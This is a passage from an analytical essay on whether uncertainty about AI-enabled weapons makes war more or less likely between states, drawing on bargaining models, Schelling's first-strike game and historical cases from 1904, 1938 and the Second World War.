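The weapon is the same in every row, and B knows no less about it in the second row than in the first, so the danger comes from A knowing more. By this reasoning, secretly testing a weapon of uncertain strength can make war more likely even though it reduces total ignorance.

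Slantchev and Tarar also give the point at which B stops gambling. B makes the safe offer only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above:

(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + C)

Here pS is A's chance of winning if it is strong, pW is its chance if it is weak, and C is the total cost of war as a share of the stakes. In the example, the threshold is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. If the weapon could change A's chance by only 0.10, the threshold would be 0.10/0.30, or one third. So the more a hidden weapon could change A's chance of winning, the surer B has to be that it works before B will give A enough to keep the peace. This is worrying for AI-enabled weapons, because estimates of what they could do range from very little to almost everything.

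These numbers depend on B making the only offer and on A having to either accept it or fight. Real negotiations are less restricted. But the contrast between the first two rows does not depend on the exact figures.

### Why a strong state can't just say so

If A's weapon works, A would like to tell B and collect its 70 without a fight. But A would say the same thing if the weapon had failed, because admitting failure would get it 20 and a successful lie would get it 70. B knows this, so it ignores the announcement. Fearon shows in a similar model that statements generally do not change the risk of war when a state loses nothing by making them.

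To convince a rival of its strength, a state has to do something a weaker state would not want to do. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Some of the most convincing actions work because they create a real risk of war, so a state trying to prevent a misunderstanding can end up starting a war.

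In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Germany's leaders misjudged Russia's willingness to fight. Fearon points out that such mistakes can cause a war even when both sides agree about who is stronger, so war does not require the disagreement about relative strength that Blainey describes.

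His example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russia therefore rated Japan's chances far lower than Japan did, and it repeatedly refused the compromises Japan proposed over Korea and Manchuria.

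The Japanese had a much better intelligence service than the Russians, and they knew, as the Russians did not, what a decade of reform and training had done for their army, which had seen little fighting. Britain, Japan's ally, was the only European power with a good idea of this. Telling the Russians would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

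Fearon's account is persuasive, but hidden strength was probably not the only reason Russians underestimated Japan. One historian he cites says that many Russians held a "derisory" view of the Japanese military, and suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this contempt. But if the contempt was simply prejudice, better information might not have changed their minds.

### Can two rational rivals both be optimistic?

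Blainey put a lot of weight on irrationality, including moods with no basis in fact and nations evading reality. Fearon asked whether two perfectly rational governments could also disagree about their chances, and he thought they could only if they had private information. He relied on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. In a related result, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same assumptions and each knows the other's estimate, they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

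In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that even private information can't make rational rivals fight out of mutual optimism. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide simultaneously whether to bet. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

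If Alice considers only her own die, she should bet when she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to bet, he must have at least a 4. A 4 can then only tie or lose, so Alice should bet only with a 5 or 6. Bob works this out too, so a 5 also becomes a bad bet. If both players bet only with a 6, they will always tie and still pay the fee, so neither should ever bet.

Fey and Ramsay proved that two countries, A and B, will not both choose war if they start from the same assumptions, both know when they are about to fight, and either can choose a settlement instead. Across all the situations in which both chose war, A's average chance of winning would have to be at least its average share of a settlement plus its costs of war, and the same would have to hold for B. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + the two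 countries' costs of war, which is impossible. The result still holds under some kinds of bad reasoning, such as a leader's habit of ignoring unwelcome news, but it can fail if the countries start from different assumptions.

Slantchev and Tarar replied that the theorem assumes one country can impose peace on another. In their example, a war would be worth 25 out of 100 to each side, while the settlement gives one side 80 and the other 20. The country that gets 20 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because its opponent can choose the settlement for both of them. So there is no war, even though both sides know everything and one would do better by attacking. A real war differs from a bet because one side can start it without the other's consent.

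Fey and Ramsay had argued that when A rejects a low offer, B learns that A is strong and is no longer optimistic, so B would improve the offer if it had a hotline to A's capital. War still follows in the model, they said, only because B has no chance to call. Slantchev and Tarar answered that this depends on A being either strong or weak. If A might also be moderately strong, B can learn from a refusal that A isn't weak, make a slightly better offer, and still offer too little. They added that if B could always reopen the talks before A was able to attack, B would never concede anything, because it could keep what it had by talking forever.

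Later in 2011, in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay considered models in which either side can start a war, and found that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. By then much of the dispute was about what counts as mutual optimism. Neither pair of researchers denies that private information can lead to war.

Slantchev and Tarar make the stronger argument about real crises, since attackers do not ask for consent. But the dice game still suggests a good rule for a government facing unfamiliar weapons, which is to ask what an opponent knows when it looks weaker but refuses to back down. Russia had repeated opportunities to ask this about Japan in 1904.

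### Bargaining over AI

Rendall and colleagues apply Fearon's theory to AI. They expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power because assessments of it are so imprecise. They warn that two countries might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

This argument is missing a step. Imprecise assessments leave both sides unsure, but two governments that are equally unsure can still settle, as A and B could when neither knew whether the weapon worked. For bargaining to fail, something has to make their estimates differ, so that each side rates its own chances higher than its rival does.

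Their warning about undetected cyberattacks is a better example. Suppose A has secretly broken into the networks that B uses to command its forces. A now puts its chance of winning at 0.70, while B, which suspects nothing, puts A's chance at 0.40. These are the beliefs that ruled out a settlement earlier, and neither side reasoned badly in reaching them. A could prove its strength by revealing the break-in, but B would then close the hole and A would lose its advantage, so the break-in is much more useful to A in a war than in a negotiation.

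Rendall and colleagues think miscalculation would be even more likely in a crisis, when officials would face a flood of AI-generated data and propaganda, some of it from third parties, and have little time to check it. But they also say that advanced AI might supply better information, help monitor arms agreements, and be less affected by the emotions that distort human judgement. AI could therefore widen or narrow the gap between two governments' estimates, and Rendall and colleagues do not say which effect would be larger.

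Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, also starts from Fearon, but worries more about whether states could keep a bargain than about what they know. Delaney agrees that data centres are easier to see than what runs inside them, and gives an example of Soviet bluffing in which the air force reportedly flew the same aircraft over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate its fleet. An AI programme would have even less to display than an air force.

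Delaney expects spies to reduce the problem, because a government with agents inside its rival's leading AI project would have a decent idea of what the project could do. Partial information could be enough. If spies raised B's estimate of A's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.55, B would concede up to 65 and A would still demand at least 60, so a settlement would be possible again.

Japan's excellent spies were part of the reason Japan and Russia disagreed about their relative strength in 1904. They learned a great deal about Russia, while Russia learned little about Japan and did not realise how well informed its opponent was. Spying reduces such disagreement when it corrects the side that underestimates its rival, but it can also create new disagreement. If B steals the design of A's weapon and secretly builds a defence against it, A will go on believing in an advantage it no longer has.

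### Whether the same evidence leads to the same belief

Harsanyi's argument, which assumes perfectly rational people, implies that two governments with identical evidence about an AI-enabled weapon should agree on its strength. If they do, shared ignorance is fairly safe. But Fearon thought it "entirely plausible" that military analysts in different countries would draw different conclusions from the same facts, because the world is complicated and people differ in how well they cope with that. He set this possibility aside because it did not fit a strictly rational theory, without claiming that it was rare.

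There is some evidence of such disagreement about AI. Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. A reader who had also looked into the question put it below 10%, because nuclear retaliation and other defences would be so hard to overcome. Neither appears to have had secret information. They started with different ideas about how much intelligence can achieve in war, and no event so far has shown which of them is right. This was only an argument between two people online, but military planners would lack precedents too.

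When neither side knows whether a weapon works, negotiations can fail just because the two sides start from different assumptions. Suppose again that A's untested weapon gives A a 0.80 chance of winning if it works and 0.30 if it fails, but that A's generals now think it has an 80% chance of working and B's generals think it has a 20% chance. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.70 by its own estimate and 0.40 by B's. No settlement is acceptable to both, even though neither side is hiding anything.

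New evidence would bring the two estimates closer, but ambiguous evidence would do so slowly. Suppose both sides watch a trial whose result is twice as likely if the weapon works as if it doesn't. A's estimate of its own chance of winning rises to about 0.74, and B's estimate of A's chance rises to about 0.47. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.28, which is still above the 0.20 limit for a settlement. A settlement would become possible only if the result were about five times as likely with a working weapon as with a failed one. METR's time horizons and most other public measurements of AI were not designed to predict victory in war, and they seem unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

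Bargaining may not help much either. In the dice game, Alice learns from Bob's willingness to bet because she assumes he has seen a good number. But if B thinks A's generals are merely overconfident in their technology, B learns nothing about the weapon from their refusal to compromise. Slantchev and Tarar make a similar point about leaders who think their opponents cannot see the truth.

Different readings of the evidence need not lead to war. If each side overestimates the other's weapons, they have more room to agree. The danger comes when one side is confident in its weapons and its rival dismisses them, and there are signs that AI could produce this combination. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Another of Delaney's readers thinks foreign governments will see even very advanced AI mostly as a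 harmless commercial product, and that its military uses will be hard to see at first. A government that thought this way would offer its rival too little, much as Russia did in 1904.

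## When fear of an unmeasured weapon holds states back

The hope that weapons of unknown strength prevent wars rests on the idea that a government will settle or wait if it doubts it would win. For example, if Russia's leaders had admitted in 1904 how little they knew about the Japanese army, they might have accepted one of the compromises Japan offered.

### Caution or miscalculation

Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, at first over the number of great powers rather than over weapons. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moved from two dominant powers towards several. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* gives their two reasons. When there are many powers, an opponent on one issue is often an ally on another, so lasting hatreds are less likely. Each country also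 has to divide its attention among more rivals, so an arms race with any one of them is less likely to escalate. A war is also harder to predict when there are many powers, and those who expected fewer wars came to rely on leaders responding to this uncertainty with caution.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought divided attention would lead to mistakes instead. He wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that "uncertainty and miscalculation cause wars". Germany and France both hoped for victory in 1914 even though they believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with a plan that could succeed only if several unlikely things happened, including a German victory over the Soviet Union.

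Late in the Cold War, Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that overreaction is a lesser evil than miscalculation. At worst, overreaction wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars, whereas miscalculation can let events escalate into war between the great powers. By that standard, a government that overestimates its rival's AI makes the safer mistake, as long as fear leads it to buy weapons rather than attack.

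The view that uncertainty prevents war assumes that leaders avoid risks when they are uncertain, and the opposing view assumes that they accept them, according to Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*. He assumed that attitudes to risk vary from leader to leader, and that uncertainty comes more from changes in the international system than from the number of powers in it. In data on a century and a half of wars, he found no support for either side's hypotheses, but he did find that twentieth-century wars were closely linked to the tightening of alliance blocs. If he is right that uncertainty comes mainly from change, the speed of AI progress may matter more than how much anyone knows about AI at a given moment.

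### What a dislike of gambling does

The effect of attitudes to risk is easy to calculate for the earlier dispute over 100, in which country A has a 0.55 chance of winning a war and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The range of 45 to 65 rests on the assumption that leaders care only about the average result.

Now suppose each country also has 10 of its own, so the winner of a war ends up with 100 and the loser with nothing. Suppose too that the value leaders place on an outcome is the square root of what they end up with, a common way to represent a dislike of gambling. Then 25 is worth 5 to them and 100 is worth 10, so the first 25 matter as much as the next 75.

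A war is worth 0.55 × 10, or 5.5, to A, the same as having 30.25 for certain. Since A already has 10, it will accept as little as 20.25 of the disputed 100. A war is worth 4.5 to B, the same as having 20.25 for certain, so B will accept as little as 10.25 and let A have up to 89.75. The bargaining range has grown from 20 to 69.5.

A taste for gambling has the opposite effect. If both leaders value what they end up with at its square, A demands at least 64 and B concedes at most 43, so they can't settle, even though they agree about the odds and know that war is wasteful.

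An unmeasured weapon does not necessarily add to this caution. A's untested weapon, equally likely to work or fail, also left A with a 0.55 chance overall, so a leader who considers only the overall odds will be as cautious as with a known chance of 0.55. The unmeasured weapon restrains leaders further only if it makes the possible outcomes more extreme or if they dislike unknown odds more than known ones, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion.

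Ambiguity aversion could have a large effect. If A plans as though its weapon will fail, it gives itself a 0.30 chance of winning and would accept as little as 20. If B plans as though the same weapon will work, it gives A a 0.80 chance and would concede up to 90. These assumptions contradict each other, but they leave plenty of room for a deal, since both sides would accept any split that gives A between 20 and 90.

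### Do uncertain states fight less?

Bas and Schub's *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016) used a new measure of how unpredictable a war would be, which accounts for other countries that might join in, and found that uncertainty makes conflict less likely. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that moving from a very predictable system (the 10th percentile) to a very unpredictable one (the 90th) lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%. When Bas and Schub counted conflicts per year instead, the expected number fell from about 11 to less than 1. The first drop is a little over a third and the second is more than nine tenths, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Some of the regional results were not statistically significant.

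This is probably the best statistical evidence that uncertainty makes states cautious, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about untested weapons. Bas and Schub derived their measure of uncertainty from how power is spread among states. Their data on conflict also include threats and shows of force, most of which never become wars.

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, uses a formal model to reach the opposite conclusion. In the model, a government divides resources with an opposing group whose military power is uncertain. The government offers enough to guarantee peace when the uncertainty is low, but keeps more for itself and risks a war when it is high. B took a similar gamble when only A knew whether A's weapon worked.

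Uncertainty can hold leaders back only if they notice it. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders often exaggerate how precise their information is, especially when they have no combat experience or when they leave diplomatic officials out of the estimating. No leader has experienced a war between two armies equipped with advanced AI, and those who have seen such weapons only in demonstrations may feel surer than they should.

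Waltz, despite his general view, thought uncertainty restrained states with nuclear weapons. A government fighting a conventional war is unsure whether it will win but expects to survive a defeat, whereas in a nuclear war it is unsure whether it will survive. Errors in estimating the enemy's strength hardly matter there, since losing two cities or ten would be a catastrophe.

Waltz added that new technology does not upset this kind of deterrence, because missiles don't have to fight other missiles. The British *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fought each other and its guns had a longer range. Most AI-enabled weapons are more like battleships in this respect, since drones have to get past jammers and other drones, and cyber operations have to beat the other side's defenders. By Waltz's reasoning, doubt about such weapons should restrain governments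 only if the worst damage they could do is close to that of a nuclear weapon.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

The discussion so far has assumed that the weapons already exist. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) examines how doubt affects the decision to build them. In its model, a small power can invest in acquiring advanced weapons, and only it learns whether it succeeded. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack.

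The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which attacks regardless of what it finds, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. The big power worries that the small power might be a "crazy" type that could pass its weapons to terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but can't determine what a state intends to do with them.

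If inspectors reveal everything, an opportunistic big power will attack whenever the small power is unarmed, so the small power always tries to arm. If the small power refuses inspection, the opportunist may leave it alone even when it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". The small power then needs weapons less and may not try to build them, although the bluff works only because it sometimes does try. A small power that has built weapons also keeps quiet, because the big power might take an open display as a sign that it is the crazy type and attack.

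Doves and hawks both gain from the ambiguity. Neither needs an inspector's report to decide what to do, and both are better off if the small power is less likely to be armed. Opportunists lose information they would have used, so some prefer inspections. The small power gains if it is unarmed and doubt protects it, but loses if it is armed and an opportunist attacks by mistake.

Doubt takes the place of actual weapons only when the weapons are moderately expensive. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them anyway, the big power gains nothing by allowing ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power builds them whether or not anyone can inspect.

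Less arming does not always mean less war, however. Weapons help the small power only if its attempt to build them succeeds and the big power then attacks. It will therefore be willing to go either way on building them only when:

chance of attack = cost of trying / (chance of success × value of the weapons in a war)

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.40, attempts to arm succeed half the time, and one small power in ten is the crazy type. Suppose also that the big power is a dove 50% of the time, an opportunist 35.5% of the time and a hawk 14.5% of the time. With full inspection, the small power ends up armed half the time and the chance of attack is about 32%. With ambiguity, under one set of values that meets the model's conditions, the small power is armed 33% of the time, but the chance of attack rises to 40%. If most opportunists were only slightly tempted to attack, ambiguity could reduce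 both figures.

For AI, the middle range of costs may be narrow. A small state can't afford to train the most advanced models, but it could run a stolen or published one cheaply. The theoretical model also assumes that the owner knows what it has and that inspectors can measure it, so it shows that strength hidden from a rival can also restrain that rival. When even the owner doesn't know how well its weapon works, an inspection can reveal less, and the owner has less to hide by refusing one.

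A state may also face one enemy that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack to stop it from becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this problem and finds that the state can do best by leaving both unsure of its strength, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam Hussein's attempt to keep his enemies unsure ended with the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

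### British fear of bombing in 1938

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and Britain had to decide whether to risk a war over it. Many people in Britain expected such a war to open with a "knock-out blow". *Facing Armageddon* (2008), from the air-power history blog Airminded, describes the widespread assumption that bombing would cause mass panic and force the government to surrender within days or weeks.

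British officials expected a German air offensive to last sixty days and assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. The Air Staff's 1936 estimate of 600 tons a day therefore implied 1.8 million casualties. According to another Airminded post, *The expected holocaust*, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, gave the same total in 1937, with 600,000 dead and 1.2 million wounded. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians over the whole of the Second World War.

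The multiplier of fifty came from a few German raids in the First World War, when casualties from all air raids and shelling from the sea peaked at about 600 in a month. Nobody in 1938 knew how a large modern city would hold up under months of bombing, so some of the error came from ignorance that both sides shared. But the Germans knew much better than the British what German bombers could do. The Luftwaffe had asked General Hellmuth Felmy to study an air war against Britain, and in September 1938 he reported that it lacked the means for a decisive one.

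Historians disagree about how much the fear mattered. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* treats simple fear as an important element of appeasement and quotes Correlli Barnett's claim that the British "were obsessed by fear of the bomber". A. J. P. Taylor thought the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, acted out of sympathy for the German minority's claim to self-determination, not because of military weakness or fear of air attack. General Ismay also argued for delay in a secret note to the Cabinet dated 20 September, now held by The National Archives. He advised that time was on Britain's side and that, if war had to come, it would be better to fight it six to twelve months later.

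Britain's declaration of war in September 1939 also suggests that fear was not the whole explanation, since the official forecast had by then risen to 700 tons of bombs a day, with perhaps 3,500 tons on the first day. By that time Britain had more fighters and radar stations, and Hitler had broken the promises he made at Munich. Fear of an unmeasured weapon probably did help to hold Britain back in 1938, but it did not restrain Germany, which took the Sudetenland and then the rest of the Czech lands.

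### Why Germany did not use nerve agents

German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 and the deadlier sarin in 1938. These chemicals stop the body from controlling its muscles, including those used for breathing, and a tiny dose can kill. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War. Britain and the United States had nothing like it and learned what it was only when they captured German stocks in 1945.

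Hitler discussed using tabun in May 1943 with Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at IG Farben. By Ambros's account after the war, Hitler believed that only Germany had it. Ambros answered that the Allies probably knew of it too, since the basic chemistry had been in print for decades, and that they could produce more if Germany started using it. German experts had also noticed that American journals were no longer publishing on related compounds. Flyorov had correctly inferred a secret weapons program from a similar silence about atomic fission, but the Germans were wrong to infer nerve agent research from this one, because American censors were protecting research on insecticides, including DDT.

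The Germans knew how deadly tabun was, but not whether the Allies had it too. The Allies didn't, and they had done nothing deliberate to mislead Germany, but the possibility that they had it helped to deter Germany from using its own. If Germany had been able to inspect Allied arsenals, it would have learned that it had a monopoly.

Ambros's account isn't enough to establish all of this, because the Allies later convicted him of war crimes and he had reason to present himself as a voice of restraint. Germany also had good reason to fear retaliation with gases the Allies certainly had. Churchill had publicly promised in 1942 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. By 1943 Allied bombers could reach those cities, many German civilians had no gas masks, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Mustard gas and phosgene might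 have deterred Hitler without any false belief about tabun, and his mistake about tabun may only have kept him from thinking Germany could win a gas exchange. The case also concerns restraint in a war that had already begun.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel has never said that it has nuclear weapons. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help and is thought to have assembled its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967. In September 1969, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare such weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to give them up. Outside analysts now commonly estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads.

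Deterrence theory usually implies that a country with such weapons should show them. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, therefore describes Israel's silence as especially puzzling. Baliga and Sjöström cite the explanation that silence deters Israel's enemies without inviting sanctions or encouraging a regional arms race. If this is right, the policy restrains Israel's friends as well as its enemies, because a public declaration would have forced American presidents to respond.

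The record on war is mixed. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, although many governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb. They attacked territory that Israel had occupied in 1967 and did not try to overrun Israel itself. Fear of nuclear weapons may explain this restraint, but so may the Egyptian army's reluctance to advance beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. Waltz cites the attack as an example of a country going to war for political reasons without expecting a military victory. In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, none with chemical warheads, although it had some. It may have feared a nuclear reply from Israel or retaliation by the United States.

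Ambiguity also carried a risk of the kind Baliga and Sjöström describe. Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona in May 1967, and Israeli leaders feared an attack on the reactor would follow. That fear added to their reasons for striking first that June.

Since the 1980s, doubt about Israel's nuclear arsenal has probably done little to deter its neighbours. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the plant, and Israel's neighbours have long taken the arsenal for granted. Its size and when Israel would use it remain uncertain. But as Waltz argued, a rival that is sure a weapon exists and could destroy a city needs to know little else to be deterred. Rivals can't yet be that sure about AI-enabled weapons of unknown strength.

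### Whether lasting uncertainty about AI favours cooperation

Eric Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, applies the optimistic view to AI. Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks that uncertainty about AI is built into the technology and will last. Experts disagree about what present systems can do, and AI that helps to develop better AI makes surprising leaps more likely. States also don't know what their rivals have learned about them. In 2023 the United States discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. No one can predict which of these uncertainties future AI will remove.

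Drexler concludes from this that no state can justifiably be confident of winning an AI race, so states should look for arrangements that would keep them safe if they lost. He proposes starting with cooperation on safety standards, defensive uses of AI and ways to verify agreements. States would give up little by doing this, even if the rivalry continued. His reasoning resembles that of the risk-averse leaders who would accept 20 rather than fight a war worth 45 on average.

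Drexler acknowledges that governments may read the same situation differently, so that one country's precaution looks like aggression to another. He also thinks the most dangerous moment could come when the uncertainty ends. If one side came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing, it might take extreme measures. He mentions exploding nuclear weapons high above the coast to destroy electronics in data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. His case for stability therefore depends on every major power remaining uncertain, including those investing heavily to end that uncertainty.

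The restraint that uncertainty produces may also be less stable than it looks. Pruet and colleagues, who don't mention Drexler, warned in February 2026 that uncertainty, to the extent that it leads to inaction, may have created "a period of false stability". Scientists can't say whether AI will soon overturn present defences, so expensive preparations seem premature and governments put them off. From outside, this indecision looks like deliberate caution, but these governments may act quite differently once they learn more.

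Pruet and colleagues add that a state has less reason to escalate if it thinks it could respond to a breakthrough in time, but may find preventive war attractive if it fears its opponent is about to gain an advantage. The same uncertainty can support either belief. Drexler's argument works for a government that thinks it has years to respond, but much less well for one that thinks it may have only months.

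They want AI companies to reduce the uncertainty as quickly as possible, but they concede to Drexler that understanding a rival better can encourage adventurism by making a government confident of victory. Their strongest reply to him concerns preparation. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break common forms of encryption, and the US standards agency announced a competition for replacements about twenty years later. Even once good replacements exist, organisations need many years to adopt them. A government that waits until it knows what AI can do to its submarines or its codes may then have far less time to prepare.

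## The pressure to strike first in a crisis

Waiting makes sense under uncertainty only if a government can survive what may happen while it waits. In a crisis, a leader who can't tell what a rival's AI-enabled weapons would do must also consider that the rival may be about to use them. The leader may then attack first to avoid being attacked, even without wanting a war.

### How fear of attack feeds on itself

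Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem using the example of a burglary. A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think the homeowner expects him to shoot and will therefore fire in self-defence. Each step in this reasoning seems to give both of them another reason to fire.

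Schelling wanted to know whether the spiral could trap two people who reason correctly, so he modeled it as a game. The players can be pictured as two countries, A and B. Each gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. Peace is worth twice as much as a successful surprise attack, so neither country wants war for its own sake. Schelling then added a chance that each country would attack anyway, through accident, irrationality or a secret preference for war.

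Suppose the chance that each country will attack anyway is 0.2. Each can expect 0.64 if both decide to wait, but only 0.4 if it decides to attack, so both wait. But if the chance that B will attack anyway rises above 0.5, A does better by attacking. B can work this out, so it attacks too.

Schelling found that fear does not build up gradually in this game. If the original danger is large enough to make one country attack, both do; otherwise, neither needs to worry about what the other thinks it is thinking. In his example, both countries wait just as surely when the chance on each side is 0.4 as when it is 0.01.

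The fear grows step by step only if each side becomes more likely to fire without deciding to. Nervousness can have this effect. The burglar sees the homeowner's hand shaking and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the homeowner further. Schelling thought warning systems could have the same effect on governments. A government that fears an attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Its rival then has more to fear and tells its own officers to act on weaker evidence too.

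In the basic game, each country knows exactly how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Real governments can only estimate this, and opacity makes their estimates worse.

### When it pays to strike

A simple rule, equivalent to a formula in one of Schelling's footnotes, shows how an unknown weapon changes the decision. Suppose striking first would cost a government a, being struck would cost it b, and it loses nothing if neither side attacks. If p is the chance that the rival is about to attack, waiting costs p × b on average. The government does better by striking when this is more than a, or when:

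p > a / b

If a is 30 and b is 100, the government should strike only if it believes the chance of attack is above 30%.

Suppose the rival has an AI-enabled weapon that nobody has seen in use, and there is a one-in-five chance that it would raise the loss from being struck from 100 to 500. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 500, or 180, and the threshold for striking first falls to 30/180, or about 17%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 20% would have waited before but will now strike, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions and thinks the weapon will probably make no difference.

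The threshold falls because the uncertainty is lopsided. At best, a new weapon turns out to be harmless, but the worst case has no obvious limit, particularly for leaders who take superintelligence seriously. If the uncertainty were symmetric, with the harm from being struck equally likely to fall to 50 or rise to 150, the average would still be 100 and the threshold would stay at 30%.

The government may also doubt its own weapon. Suppose it planned to attack with an AI-enabled weapon that has an even chance of working. If the weapon works, the loss from striking first is 30, as before, but if it fails, the enemy retaliates at nearly full strength and the loss is 90. The average loss is 60, twice the original figure, and the threshold rises to 60/180, or 33%.

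| What the government doubts | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Strike if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weapon | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The rival's weapon | 30 | 180 | 17% |
| Its own weapon | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Both weapons | 60 | 180 | 33% |

Uncertainty about the strength of a rival's weapon increases the pressure on a government to strike first, while uncertainty about the strength of its own weapon reduces that pressure. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers, so uncertainty has no fixed overall effect.

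The rule also implies that hidden strength is more dangerous in a crisis than shared ignorance. Suppose only B has a new weapon, and A doesn't know whether it works. A fears the weapon whether or not B knows, so A's threshold falls in either case. But if B doesn't know either, its doubts about the weapon give it a reason to hesitate that it wouldn't have if it knew the weapon worked.

B may also know that its weapon is useless. It would then not intend to use the weapon and might not realise how frightened A has become. Telling A that the weapon is useless would not help much, because a country planning a surprise attack would say the same.

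### When rivals read the situation differently

Schelling's two countries agree about what peace and war are worth. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; journal version 2010), the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel examined rivals who judge their situation slightly differently. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Each receives slightly inaccurate information about the current value of peace and cannot see the other's information. They say it makes little difference whether the uncertainty is about the value of peace or the gains from attacking, so the argument also applies to weapons of uncertain strength.

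Chassang and Padro i Miquel separate two motives for war. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The preemptive motive is the losses it would avoid by attacking an aggressive opponent instead of being caught unprepared. If both groups know everything, only the predatory motive matters, because a group that expects peace has no surprise attack to fear. In that case, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to keep, since even the attacker suffers more in a war.

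If the groups have private information, each must consider that the other may have received bad news and decided to attack. The preemptive motive then matters too, however small the errors in their information become. When the groups are equally strong, peace can last only if a group would lose more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by staying peaceful while the opponent attacked.

For example, suppose peace is worth 100 to each group, a surprise attack 70, a war in which both attack 30, and being surprised 10. A group loses 30 by attacking a peaceful opponent and 20 by staying peaceful against an attacker, so peace can last. Now suppose both groups acquire more destructive weapons, and the last three values fall to 60, 25 and −30. Attacking a peaceful opponent is now less attractive, because a group loses 40 by doing it. But a group now loses 55 by staying peaceful against an attacker,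 so peace breaks down.

In the model, extremely destructive weapons favour peace because it hardly matters who fires first when both sides face ruin. Weapons of middling power can make peace less stable if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this difference to explain how nuclear weapons could have helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. Many AI-enabled weapons are probably more like the guns than the nuclear weapons. A cyber operation that shut down an army's communications in the first hour would hurt the side that waited far more than the side that attacked.

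They also found that peace can be easier to keep between unequal groups. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group gains little by launching one, but the weaker group still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. This partly supports Blainey's view that a clear difference in strength prevents wars.

In the model, the danger arises because each government interprets the evidence privately. Two governments that were equally unsure of a weapon could still predict each other if they knew they had reached the same estimate. Governments that study foreign AI through their own spies and tests are unlikely to reach the same estimate and know that they have.

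### Less time to check

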